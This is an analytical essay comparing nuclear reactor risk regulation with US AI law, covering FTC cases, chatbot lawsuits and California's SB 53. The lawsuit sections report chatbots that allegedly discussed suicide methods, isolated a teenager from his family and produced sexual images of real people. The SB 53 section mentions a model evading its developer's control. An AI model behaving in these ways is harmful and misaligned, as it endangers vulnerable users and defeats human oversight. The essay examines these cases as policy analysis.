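An example with invented numbers shows the method. A relief valve opens to let off steam when the pressure in a reactor gets too high. Suppose it sticks open once in 50 years of operation, a chance of 0.02 per year, letting water escape. Operators can stop the leak by closing a second valve, and do so in time nine times out of ten. If they don't, emergency pumps should replace the lost water, but these fail one time in 100.

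| Do operators close the second valve? | Do the pumps keep the core covered? | Result | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes (0.9) | Not needed | Core safe | 0.018 |
| No (0.1) | Yes (0.99) | Core safe | 0.00198 |
| No (0.1) | No (0.01) | Core damage | 0.00002 |

The chance of core damage by this path is 0.02 × 0.1 × 0.01 per year, or once in 50,000 years. A full study adds up the chances for many such paths.

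The calculation assumes that the pumps are no more likely to fail when the operators have missed the leak. If operators who miss the leak also switch off the pumps half the time, because they think the reactor has too much water, the last probability rises from 0.01 to 0.5. The accident would then happen about once every 1,000 years per reactor, or about once every 14 years with 70 reactors running.

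### What the 1975 study found

Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology led the study, and the NRC published it in 1975 as the Reactor Safety Study, or WASH-1400. It estimated that a reactor's core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation, but that most meltdowns would kill few people or none. Its summary estimated that 100 reactors were about as likely as meteorites to kill 1,000 people in a single accident.

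A review committee under the physicist Harold Lewis reported in 1978 that the study's method was sound but that it had greatly understated the uncertainty in its risk estimates. The committee could not tell whether the estimates were too high or too low, and it found the study's summary misleading. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary and stopped treating the overall risk estimate as reliable.

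The study's ranking of accidents deserved more attention than its overall estimate of meltdown risk. It found that small leaks were much more likely than the big pipe break and could lead to the same consequences. According to the President's Commission, the NRC did not use this finding systematically when it reviewed designs. The Commission added that American plants had by then run for more than 400 reactor-years, so on the study's figures an accident like Three Mile Island "should have been expected". That claim is hard to reconcile with the study's overall estimate, which implies only about a 2% chance of a meltdown in 400 reactor-years. It makes more sense if it refers to small leaks in general, most of which would not damage the core if operators handled them properly.

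Insurers may have judged the risk better than Rasmussen did. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, cites a 1981 analysis which found that nuclear insurance premiums implied serious core damage about once in 400 reactor-years, a rate 50 times the Rasmussen estimate. A 1992 review of actual accidents found the insurers' figure more accurate. But the 1981 analysis came out two years after Three Mile Island. If the premiums it used were also set after the accident, the insurers had evidence that Rasmussen lacked.

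### Davis-Besse, September 1977

On September 24, 1977, a false signal cut off part of the water supply that removed heat from the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio. Pressure rose, and a relief valve opened and closed nine times before sticking open. The control circuit was missing a relay, according to the NRC's *Half-trip of SFRCS Causes RCS Pressure Rise at Davis-Besse 1*.

The operators then misjudged how much water the reactor held because they relied on the level in the pressurizer, a tank connected to the cooling system. Steam forming elsewhere in the system pushed that level up even as water escaped through the valve. Fearing the system was too full, they cut back the emergency pumps. Someone realized after 20 to 25 minutes that the valve was open, and closed the backup valve. The reactor was running at only 9% of full power, so the core survived.

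Several people understood the danger. Joe Kelly, an engineer at the manufacturer Babcock & Wilcox, suggested in November that the company warn its customers. A colleague replied that the operators had done the right thing, according to Devanney's *A Little Background*. In February 1978 Bert Dunn, who was in charge of emergency cooling analysis there, wrote a much stronger memo. He warned that at full power, damage to the fuel would have been "quite possible, perhaps probable". An NRC official had raised a similar concern in January. An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, independently identified the misleading water level. His analysis reached the manufacturer, the NRC and its independent safety committee, but none of them told the operators of other plants.

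This failure complicates the case for comprehensive statutes. The companies had licenses, they reported the event, and both the manufacturer and the regulator investigated it. But nobody was responsible for making sure that control room operators at one plant learned from events at another.

### Three Mile Island, March 1979

At 4 a.m. on March 28, 1979, a similar sequence began at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, in another Babcock & Wilcox reactor, this time running close to full power. The relief valve stuck open. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received a signal to close, but the operators thought it meant the valve had closed. More than 100 alarms went off. The pressurizer level rose, and the operators cut the emergency flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. The leak lasted over two hours. Later inspections showed that about half of the core had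 melted.

Almost all of the most dangerous radioactive material stayed inside the plant. The President's Commission reported that 13 to 17 curies of radioactive iodine escaped, while 7.5 million curies stayed in the reactor's cooling system. The Commission cited a projection of 0.7 additional cancer deaths among the two million people living within 50 miles, about 325,000 of whom would die of cancer anyway. The accident cost at least $1 billion, mostly for cleanup and replacement electricity, and the reactor never ran again. Insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, well within their first layer of coverage.

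Licensing did not prevent the accident, but it probably limited the harm. Regulators had required a containment building to guard against large pipe breaks, and it also helped in a small one, which they had barely studied. Other precautions fit the accident poorly. Officials had planned to protect people within two miles of the plant, but during the crisis the NRC considered evacuating those as far as 20 miles away.

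The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island put much of the blame on how the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) regulated. The NRC concentrated on licensing new plants and gave too little attention to running ones. It had licensed the reactor to operate 13 months before the accident with several safety questions unresolved. Its rules had become so extensive that companies treated compliance as if it were safety. The President's Commission recommended reorganizing the agency, training operators better and systematically reviewing operating experience.

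### Scoring near misses

The NRC set up its Accident Sequence Precursor Program in the summer of 1979 and released the program's first major report in June 1982, according to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004). The program estimates how close each precursor, or near miss, came to core damage.

The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) explains two kinds of score. One is used when something has disrupted a running reactor. Analysts take what happened as given and calculate the chance that core damage would have followed. In the event tree above, the valve has already stuck, so the probability of that failure becomes 1 and the score is 0.1 × 0.01, or 1 in 1,000. The NRC also gives the 1977 Davis-Besse event a score of 1 in 1,000, using a much more detailed model.

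Analysts score broken equipment by the extra risk it adds while it is broken. Suppose a reactor normally has a 2-in-100,000 chance of core damage per year, which rises to 6 in 100,000 when a backup generator is broken. If the generator is broken for 90 days, the extra risk is 4 in 100,000 × 90/365, or about 1 in 100,000. An event generally counts as a precursor if the extra risk is at least 1 in a million. If it is at least 1 in 1,000, the event generally counts as a significant precursor, which the NRC reports to Congress.

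Plant owners filed 165 event reports in 2024, according to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025). Analysts screened out 141, examined the rest and identified ten precursors, including one that had no event report. There were 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, the fewest for any ten-year period in the program's history. Two of the 74 accounted for about 65% of the risk, so a count of incidents would be a poor measure of how dangerous the decade was.

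The scores do not measure how important a near miss's lesson is. In the NRC's list, at least 20 events before Three Mile Island score higher than Davis-Besse, including a 1975 fire at Browns Ferry in Alabama that scored 4 in 10. Officials who started with the highest scores would have reached Davis-Besse late. It was important because of why the operators cut back the pumps, and someone had to read the account to learn that.

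Near-miss reporting also does not capture problems nobody notices. In 2002, workers at Davis-Besse found that acid had eaten most of the way through the steel lid of the reactor vessel. The corrosion had gone on for years even though the NRC regularly inspected the plant. The NRC estimated the resulting risk of core damage at 6 in 1,000.

### What licensing cost

In 1979 American utilities had 72 reactors running and permits to build 92 more. They abandoned about 40 of the 92 and canceled every reactor they had ordered after 1973. Many of the plants they finished cost several times the original estimate. On Long Island, a utility spent almost $6 billion on the Shoreham plant, which it had expected to cost less than $100 million. After Three Mile Island the NRC required evacuation plans, the local county refused to take part in one, and Shoreham never went into commercial operation.

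Critics of the NRC blame rules that changed during construction. The two-step process let utilities start building before they had finished the design, so a new requirement could force workers to tear out and redo what they had built. Delays also added interest costs. A utility that had borrowed $2 billion at 12% owed another $240 million for each year the plant stood unfinished.

But utilities had begun canceling reactors before Three Mile Island, because demand for electricity grew much more slowly after the 1973 oil crisis. Many companies were also building their first nuclear plant, often to a custom design. Vogtle 3 and 4, two newer reactors in Georgia, did not go through the two-step process. The NRC approved their construction and operation together in 2012, yet they opened about seven years late and cost more than twice the estimate. Unfinished engineering, badly made parts and the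 main contractor's bankruptcy caused much of the delay and extra cost. The critics can reply that nuclear quality rules made each of those problems slower and more expensive to fix. Licensing clearly raised costs, but its share is hard to separate from the rest.

Not building nuclear plants also caused harm if coal plants were used instead. One widely used estimate for European coal plants is about 25 early deaths per terawatt-hour, mostly from air pollution. A large reactor produces about 8 terawatt-hours a year, so generating the same electricity from coal would cause about 200 early deaths a year, far more than Three Mile Island did. The figure would be much lower for natural gas or modern coal plants. This comparison also leaves out any large accidents that licensing prevented. The Soviet reactor that exploded at Chernobyl in 1986 had no containment building of the kind American regulators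 required.

The federal government has decided that the NRC is too slow. In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which told the agency to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months and revise its rules. *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) describes a 553-page proposal that the NRC issued that July. In October the agency finished its first major reactor rule under the order. The rule lets applicants use test data from demonstration reactors authorized by the Energy and War departments. According to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026), applicants must still meet the NRC's requirements and identify any differences from the demonstration reactor that could affect safety.

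According to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026), a November rule limits the independent safety committee's reviews to safety-significant issues, including "truly novel or noteworthy" technologies. This could save time on familiar designs. But the stuck valve at Three Mile Island was hardly novel, and few people at the NRC had considered small leaks noteworthy before the accident. A broad mandate doesn't guarantee safety either, since the same committee received the warning about misleading water levels and did not stop the accident.

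### How far the comparison with AI holds

Nuclear power shows that lawmakers can regulate a catastrophic risk based on a forecast. They could require containment buildings without an accurate estimate of how likely an accident was, and the buildings later helped in an accident that differed from the one they were designed for. The closest equivalent for AI would be safeguards that limit damage from many kinds of failure, such as tight controls on what a model can access.

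Risk calculations are much harder to transfer from reactors to frontier AI. Engineers understood reactor physics well and could estimate how often a valve sticks from records of many similar valves, but they badly misjudged how operators would behave. Nobody can yet list all the ways a frontier model might fail, let alone assign each a probability. Copies of a model also share the same flaws, so using one copy to check another may add little protection. People who want to misuse a model will look for its weakest safeguard. Trout finds that insurers have done fairly well at pricing catastrophes they had anticipated, including nuclear accidents, but failed completely with those they had not, such as the attacks of September 11, 2001. This is a serious problem for proposals to make AI developers buy insurance.

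Regulators can also find and watch reactors more easily than frontier AI models. The United States has 95 reactors, and even the best-performing ones get thousands of hours of inspection a year, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report*. Since nobody can copy a reactor the way thieves could copy a model, the government can shut a reactor down by closing a single site.

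Reactors also change slowly. A plant may run for 60 years, so a lesson from one near miss can be useful for decades. The precursor program took three years to publish its first major report, in which time a frontier developer would have replaced its models several times. But a company that runs a model on its own servers can correct a fault for all its users in a day, while nuclear plants took years to install the changes required after Three Mile Island. The developer must first learn of the fault, though, and other developers whose models may share it need to hear about it too.

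## AI under existing law: regulators, state attorneys general and private lawsuits

No American agency licenses AI models the way the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses reactors. So far, most US enforcement against AI companies has used laws that are not specific to AI, such as the Federal Trade Commission's ban on unfair or deceptive practices, similar state statutes, and tort law.

### False matches and false advertising

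From 2012 to 2020, the pharmacy chain Rite Aid used facial recognition in hundreds of stores to spot people it suspected of shoplifting. When the software reported a match, employees might follow the customer, search them or tell them to leave. The FTC's complaint described thousands of false matches, which were more likely in Black and Asian neighborhoods than in white ones. One false match led staff to search an 11-year-old girl. Rite Aid had not checked how accurate the software was before using it.

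The FTC announced a settlement in December 2023, more than three years after Rite Aid stopped using the software. The settlement required the company to delete the photographs and any algorithms built from them, and banned it from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years. Rite Aid had already filed for bankruptcy, and it closed its last stores in October 2025, well before the ban would have ended. Other retailers could still learn from the complaint that they should test such software, track its mistakes and train the staff who act on it.

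Most of the FTC's other AI cases concern advertising. In September 2024 it announced actions against five companies in a sweep called Operation AI Comply. The agency's staff called three of them "oldies but not-so-goodies", according to the law firm Reed Smith's *Rewriting Rytr*, because they were familiar get-rich schemes with AI added to the sales pitch. A fourth, DoNotPay, paid $193,000 after advertising "the world's first robot lawyer" without testing whether it performed like a lawyer. In November 2024 the FTC settled with Evolv, which sold AI weapons scanners to schools. In 2022 one of its scanners missed a seven-inch knife that a student then used to stab another student.

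The advocacy group Free Press (2026) points out that these cases involved deceptive claims about AI. The cases confirm that a seller needs evidence for its claims about an AI product, as it would for any other product. That principle could apply to a frontier developer that publishes a safety policy and then secretly breaks it. It is much less useful against a developer that makes no promises, so volunteering a safety commitment creates a legal risk that competitors can avoid by not making one.

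### The Rytr order

Rytr, the fifth company in the sweep, sold an AI writing assistant with a feature for generating customer reviews. Its records showed that some subscribers had generated hundreds or thousands of them. The FTC charged that Rytr had given people the means to deceive consumers, and that it had acted unfairly by offering a service that could produce reviews without regard for accuracy. Rytr settled and agreed to stop offering any such service. The order became final on December 16, 2024, over the dissents of two commissioners. One of them, Andrew Ferguson, became the FTC's chair the next month.

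In July 2025 the White House told the FTC to review its past orders and seek to change any that "unduly burden AI innovation". The agency set the Rytr order aside that December, a year after issuing it. The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* explains that a supplier can be liable for other people's deception in at least three situations: it gives them deceptive marketing material, it sells something inherently deceptive, or it knows or should know that the buyer will use the product to break the law. Rytr had written no deceptive marketing for its customers. Its tool had honest uses, such as drafting a review for the customer to edit. The complaint had not alleged that Rytr knew of any deceptive use, or even that anyone had published the reviews.

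The new leadership concluded that the unfairness charge also failed because the complaint had not shown that the tool was likely to cause substantial injury or that the injury would outweigh its benefits. Ferguson had argued in his dissent that the FTC's theory would apply equally to the makers of pencils, printers and billboards.

Rytr's feature could write a thousand detailed reviews for one subscriber, which makes it more suspect than an ordinary writing tool. But the FTC had not traced any fake review to a deceived customer, and the agency's new leadership had good legal grounds for objecting to the order. No judge ruled on either view, because Rytr agreed to the order in 2024 and to its removal in 2025.

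The FTC's reasoning in the Rytr case could matter more for a dangerous model than it did for a review writer. A model that helps biologists design vaccines may also help someone design a pathogen. Under the same reasoning, the FTC would have trouble acting against the developer without evidence that the developer had reason to know of a particular misuse, or that substantial injury was likely. The law firm Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation* (2025) concludes that the agency will now require evidence of consumer harm before it uses its unfairness power. The statute still covers conduct that is only "likely to cause" injury, so a later FTC could act before any harm occurs.

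### State attorneys general

Each attorney general decides independently when to use the state's consumer-protection law. In September 2024 Texas settled with Pieces Technologies, whose software summarized patients' records for hospitals. The company had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000, which the state said was probably wrong. Pieces denied wrongdoing, paid no fine and agreed to explain its accuracy figures. Texas did not allege that the software had hurt any patient, which makes this one of the few cases to come before an injury, but the state could base its case on a suspicious figure in an advertisement.

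In August 2025 Reuters reported that Meta's internal guidelines had allowed its chatbots to have "sensual" conversations with children. Within two weeks, 44 attorneys general wrote to Meta and other AI companies, warning that they would hold the companies responsible for harming children. That December a similar group asked the leading chatbot companies for safety tests before release, independent audits and procedures for reporting harmful outputs. Those requests resemble the duties in a comprehensive statute, but no legislature had imposed them and the companies could refuse.

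In January 2026 Kentucky sued Character Technologies, the maker of Character.AI, becoming the first state to sue a companion-chatbot company. It alleged that the company had exposed children to sexual content and encouragement of self-harm. The suit came nearly two years after the first death that a family publicly linked to the product.

Officials moved faster against sexual images. Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X were asking Grok, the chatbot made by xAI, to undress people in photographs, and it often did. California's attorney general opened an investigation in mid-January and ordered the company to stop two days later. Such images are easy to find and the victims can usually be identified, so a regulator can tell that something is wrong without a long inquiry. California also had newer laws on sexual deepfakes, which its letter cited along with the state's general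 ban on unfair business practices.

San Francisco's city attorney had combined laws in the same way in August 2024, when he sued the operators of 16 "undressing" websites. The sites had received more than 200 million visits in six months. By the middle of 2025, about ten of them had closed or blocked Californians. A shared rule emerged from these cases that the operator of an image generator cannot put all the blame on the users who type the requests. But the rule comes from settlements, letters and site closures, and hardly at all from reasoned judgments.

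### Families against chatbot companies

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of intense conversations with characters on Character.AI. Eight months later his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google, which had hired the founders and licensed the company's technology. She claimed that the app was defectively designed, that the company had failed to warn of the app's dangers, and that it had been negligent and deceptive.

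The companies asked the federal court to dismiss *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, arguing in part that the US Constitution protects a chatbot's words as speech. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed. She wrote that she was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. She also treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as weak age checks, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. Many courts have doubted that software is a product, and the strict liability that applies to a faulty car or drug is available only for products. She also allowed the claims against Google to continue, partly on the theory that it had supplied a component.

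Other families cited the ruling, but it binds no other court. Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families in January 2026 on undisclosed terms, so no jury decided whether the design was defective and no appeals court reviewed Conway's reasoning. Character Technologies had already stopped letting minors have open-ended conversations with its characters in November 2025, 21 months after Setzer died and 13 months after his mother sued.

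Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August in *Raine v. OpenAI*, claiming defective design, failure to warn, negligence and unfair business practices. They allege that ChatGPT discussed suicide methods with him and discouraged him from confiding in his family, and that OpenAI's monitoring flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm but nobody intervened. They later added an allegation that OpenAI knowingly weakened its safeguards before releasing the model he used.

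When the family sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, and it introduced parental controls about a month later. In its formal answer in November 2025, it denied causing the death and argued that Raine had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Plaintiffs filed seven more suits against OpenAI that month. In December the estate of a Connecticut woman sued because her son, the ChatGPT user, had killed her after the chatbot allegedly fed his delusions.

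When OpenAI filed its answer in the Raine case, the case was expected to go to a jury, and no court had decided whether ChatGPT counts as a product. Other developers would learn from a verdict how one jury judged one set of facts, but the verdict would not settle the law for other courts.

These lawsuits have a better record than the regulators' cases in some respects. They came within months of the deaths, forced the release of internal documents, and led to changes before any court ordered them. Each lawsuit depended on a grieving family finding the conversations on a phone or computer.

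### The case for waiting

Ferguson described the FTC's policy to a House committee in May 2025: "We see how things go and then we address problems as they arise." He thought that if regulators stepped in early, the technology would change before they understood it, according to The Record's *FTC’s Ferguson tells lawmakers agency won’t regulate AI until after problems occur*. At a Senate hearing in 2026, he said the FTC would enforce existing laws against fraud and harm to children but was not a "general AI regulator", according to *FTC Oversight Hearing* (2026).

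The law professor Gregory Dickinson gives the fullest defense of this approach in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), which argues that society needs more protection from hasty laws than from new technology. Courts have centuries of experience with carelessness, fraud and broken promises, and they can usually apply the same principles to a new machine.

Dickinson uses elevators as one example. When they were new, courts handled accidents under the ordinary duty to take reasonable care. Legislatures then added rules that now look silly. New York barred women from operating elevators before 7 a.m., and Minnesota required licensed operators only in cities of more than 50,000 people. But Dickinson's notes also mention early statutes that required safety clutches and automatic doors, sensible rules that protected passengers in buildings where nobody had yet been hurt.

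Dickinson is most persuasive on how courts could handle opaque AI systems. A victim may be unable to say which part of a neural network went wrong, but judges have faced similar problems. Under the old doctrine of *res ipsa loquitur*, a court can presume carelessness after an accident of a kind that normally happens only through carelessness. A federal court allowed lawsuits over sudden acceleration in Toyota cars to go ahead even though the plaintiffs' expert could not identify the software fault. Courts could also make developers strictly liable for physical injuries. Conway's ruling in the Garcia case is a good example of the adaptation Dickinson has in mind.

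Courts can adapt the law only in cases that reach a decision. Dickinson cites the activist Robby Starbuck's suit against Meta as evidence that defamation law is ready for AI. Meta's chatbot had falsely placed Starbuck at the 2021 Capitol riot, and the company settled with him within four months. A Georgia judge did decide another defamation case in May 2025, ruling for OpenAI partly because the only person who had read ChatGPT's false statement hadn't believed it. Rite Aid, DoNotPay, Character Technologies and Google also settled the cases against them. A company facing a sympathetic plaintiff has good reason to settle before an appeals court can set a precedent that helps later plaintiffs.

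#### What lawmakers can know

Dickinson takes his next argument from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who held that the knowledge needed to plan an economy is scattered among millions of people and can never be collected in one place. Scientists have studied moderate drinking for a century and still disagree about whether it is harmful, and he argues that lawmakers know much less than that about generative AI. They cannot tell, for example, whether a ban on political deepfakes does more good by preventing deception than harm by suppressing good satire. When they pass such a law, they are writing a guess into law and punishing people who depart from it.

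Officials' lack of knowledge is a strong objection to a statute that fixes how a model must be designed, but a much weaker one to a statute that makes developers report what they have found, because the reports give officials some of that knowledge. Courts have a knowledge problem too, since a jury in a design-defect case may have to decide what a safer chatbot would have looked like. They have the advantage of examining one set of facts with lawyers on both sides, but only after the harm has happened.

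#### Who writes the rules

Large companies also tend to capture the rules meant to restrain them. They care more about the details than voters do, and officials depend on them for technical advice. California's privacy act of 2018 began when a wealthy real-estate developer paid for a ballot initiative. Legislators hurried to pass their own bill first, and lobbyists helped to soften it, according to Dickinson. Large firms could absorb the cost of complying more easily than their small competitors. The temporary gains that Google and Facebook made after the GDPR took effect also suggest that privacy laws can favor large firms.

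Ferguson shares this suspicion. In a January 2025 statement, he repeated his earlier warning that a "knee-jerk regulatory response" would entrench the largest technology companies. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that in 2026 he questioned whether AI companies asking for safety rules were sincere, given that they also wanted antitrust exemptions so they could agree to limit development.

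But companies can capture enforcement too, and may prefer to have no rules. Dickinson cites a letter OpenAI sent the White House in March 2025 as an example of a leading firm seeking rules against a rival, the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The same letter asked for relief from state AI laws. Dickinson also describes how agencies pick targets for political reasons or go easy on firms where their staff hope to work. He presents this as a reason not to give agencies new powers over AI, but the problem applies equally to the general powers they already have. The Rytr order, like the SEC's biggest crypto cases, did not outlast a change of president. Private suits and 50 independent attorneys general are harder to capture.

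#### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

Dickinson's main example of a technology law that aged badly is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. Congress wrote it to stop hackers from breaking into a limited set of sensitive computers. The act made it a crime to use a computer without authorization or to "exceed authorized access". Amendments in the 1990s extended it to practically any machine connected to the internet and let private parties sue. Meanwhile, people began using computers routinely at work and carrying them in their pockets. By the 2000s, an employee who checked social media at work against company policy might arguably have committed a federal crime. Employers used the law in ordinary disputes with departing staff, and prosecutors gained the power to charge almost anyone they disliked.

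The Supreme Court first interpreted the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in 2021, in *Van Buren v. United States*. A police officer had looked up a license plate for private reasons in a database he was allowed to use for work. The Court ruled 6–3 that he had not exceeded his authorized access, because the law covers obtaining information that a person is not allowed to access, not misusing information that they are. The Court noted that a broader reading could make it a crime to embellish an online-dating profile.

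The example weakens the case for writing a broad AI statute quickly, but it supports Dickinson's larger argument less well than he suggests. The trouble came more from a vague phrase with a wide scope than from a detailed rule tied to the machines of 1986, and Dickinson elsewhere recommends broad standards because courts can adapt them. Here, courts disagreed for years, and it took 35 years to get an answer from the Supreme Court. A frontier developer would have little guidance if it had to wait that long to learn what "reasonable care" required.

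#### After the harm

Dickinson wants the law to let innovation proceed until it "demonstrably causes harm". He accepts that new technology sometimes needs new law, but thinks people exercise better judgment once they can see what the problem is. He says the history of technology is not one of disasters that early legislation narrowly averted.

Thalidomide is an awkward exception, because the 1938 drug law kept it off the American market while it was injuring children elsewhere. His account works well for defamation, misleading websites and most car accidents, where harms are frequent enough for courts to learn from and small enough to compensate. In almost all the AI cases so far, the enforcer could point to someone who had been hurt or misled, such as a child who was searched, a subscriber who was cheated, a woman shown in a fake photograph or a teenager who died. In the Pieces case, the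 enforcer could at least point to a doubtful number the company had published. In the Rytr case, the FTC acted on what a tool might be used for, and its new leadership withdrew the order partly because nobody could point to a victim. A case about a dangerous capability that has not yet hurt anyone would look much more like Rytr than Rite Aid, and if the first harm is a mass disaster, there may be no defendant able to pay for it.

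### The federal effort to limit state AI laws

While the FTC was narrowing its role, the White House and its allies in Congress were trying to restrain the states. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on most state AI regulation as part of a budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it. On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which objected to a "patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes". The order created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard that would displace state ones, as Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* describes. It also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with laws the administration considered burdensome.

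The FTC had to explain when its 1914 statute overrides a state law that makes companies alter truthful AI outputs. It missed its March deadline and published a draft, the *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), on July 1. The draft gives Colorado's recently revised AI law as an example. If a company adjusted its model's answers to comply with that law, users who expected the most accurate answer would unknowingly get a different one, and the FTC could treat that as deception. Under this argument, if a company cannot obey a state law without deceiving its customers, the law conflicts with federal law, which overrides it.

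The main reason to doubt this is in the draft itself, which says that a company may be able to avoid deception by telling users truthfully what its model aims to do. A company that can comply with both laws by adding a disclosure faces little conflict. The digital-rights group EFF (2026) adds that the FTC cannot displace state AI laws that Congress has left in place, and that the government would violate the constitutional protection of speech by deciding which AI outputs are accurate enough. The think tank TechFreedom (2026) cites a court's observation that the FTC Act has "long enjoyed a cooperative relationship with state laws". It also quotes Ferguson's earlier complaint that agencies go too far when they use supposedly nonbinding policy statements to announce what are really rules.

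Attorneys general from at least 20 states, led by the Massachusetts Attorney General (2026), filed a joint comment on the draft. When the comment period closed on July 31, 2026, the statement was still a proposal, and the FTC had announced no effective date. *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026), from the law firm BCLP, notes that a policy statement is normally the least binding form of agency guidance. Even a final version would therefore have little legal force, and a judge could reject its reading of the statute. The statement could still discourage states from enforcing their laws or passing new ones, because defending a lawsuit is expensive.

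The executive order does not threaten most of the cases against chatbot makers, which rest mainly on general consumer and injury law. The order is aimed at statutes written for AI, and it directs officials to spare child-safety laws in the legislation they recommend to Congress. It also does not invalidate any state law by itself, according to the law firm Alston & Bird's *FTC Reverses Rytr Consent Order Amid Push for Federal AI Standards*. State AI laws remain enforceable unless Congress or a court displaces them, including the statutes that California and other states have written for frontier developers.

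## California's SB 53: a disclosure law for frontier developers

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires the largest frontier developers to publish safety plans and follow them, and all frontier developers to report certain incidents to the state. Developers don't need the state's permission to train or release a model. State Senator Scott Wiener wrote the law after the governor vetoed his earlier bill, which would have required much more of the companies.

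### SB 1047 and the veto

The legislature passed Wiener's first bill, SB 1047, in August 2024. *SB 53* (2025), a July analysis by California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists the earlier bill's main duties. Before training a model, a developer would have needed a safety protocol and the ability to shut the model down. Before releasing it, the developer would have had to assess its risks and adopt reasonable safeguards. The bill would have prohibited the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. Outside auditors would have checked compliance every year, and a new state body, the Board of Frontier Models, would have overseen developers.

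Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. He agreed that California "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur", but he wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems were developing. He also objected that the bill selected models by size and cost, so it might miss a small, specialized model that was just as dangerous and would apply strict standards even to basic uses of a large one.

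Newsom then asked academics and policy experts to propose a better framework. Their June 2025 report recommended more transparency, outside assessments, whistleblower protections and a system for reporting incidents. Wiener based SB 53 on these recommendations, but legislators cut the bill back before passing it. The July version would have required annual outside audits from 2030 and made companies publish their assessments of risks from models they used internally. By September, according to a second analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, legislators had responded to opponents' concerns by dropping the audits, making those assessments confidential and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. One change broadened the law by lowering the threshold for a catastrophe from more than 100 people killed or seriously injured to more than 50.

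Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. Like that bill, SB 53 selects companies by the computing power they use, and it adds a test based on revenue, so it did not resolve his complaint about size.

### Which companies the law covers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Ten thousand chips that each performed 10^15 operations a second would need almost four months to do this. Anyone who has trained such a model, or started to, is a frontier developer. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Most of the law's duties apply only to large frontier developers.

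Revenue is a reasonable measure of whether a company can afford to comply, but it doesn't show well how dangerous the company's models are. A startup that had raised billions from investors but sold very little could train a model as capable as its rivals' and still have only the lighter duties. The legislature acknowledged that smaller companies might pose catastrophic risks in the future. Starting in 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions, but only the legislature can change them.

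### Promises that companies write themselves

Each large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" that describes its approach to ten subjects. These include how it decides that a model's capabilities have become dangerous, what safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside assessors, and how it protects unreleased model weights (the numbers a thief would need to copy the model). The developer must follow its framework and review it at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons, so it can weaken a safeguard up to a month before explaining why.

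SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to cover certain subjects but doesn't set the standard it must meet, so a framework could commit a company to months of testing by outsiders or to very little. The law partly fixes a weakness in the Federal Trade Commission's deception cases, where a developer can avoid legal risk by promising nothing. Under SB 53, every large developer has to promise something and may not make materially false or misleading statements about whether it is keeping that promise. Promising less still reduces a developer's legal risk, so a cautious lawyer will advise it.

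A developer must also publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. Smaller frontier developers need only supply basic facts, such as the release date, the languages the model supports, and its intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. A system card of the kind leading companies already published with their models can serve as the report. Companies may remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but they must describe the kind of information they removed and keep the full version for five years.

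The law requires a report only when outsiders get access to a model, so a model that a company uses only internally doesn't need one. Instead, large developers send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, either every three months or on another "reasonable schedule" that they choose.

### Which incidents companies must report

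The reporting rules depend on the law's definition of catastrophic risk, which is narrower than the figures of 50 people or $1 billion suggest. The harm must come from a single incident in which a frontier model does one of three things:

- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or acts that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person committed them, without meaningful human oversight
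- evades the control of its developer or user

The definition excludes risks from information already publicly accessible in similar form, risks from lawful activity by the federal government, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

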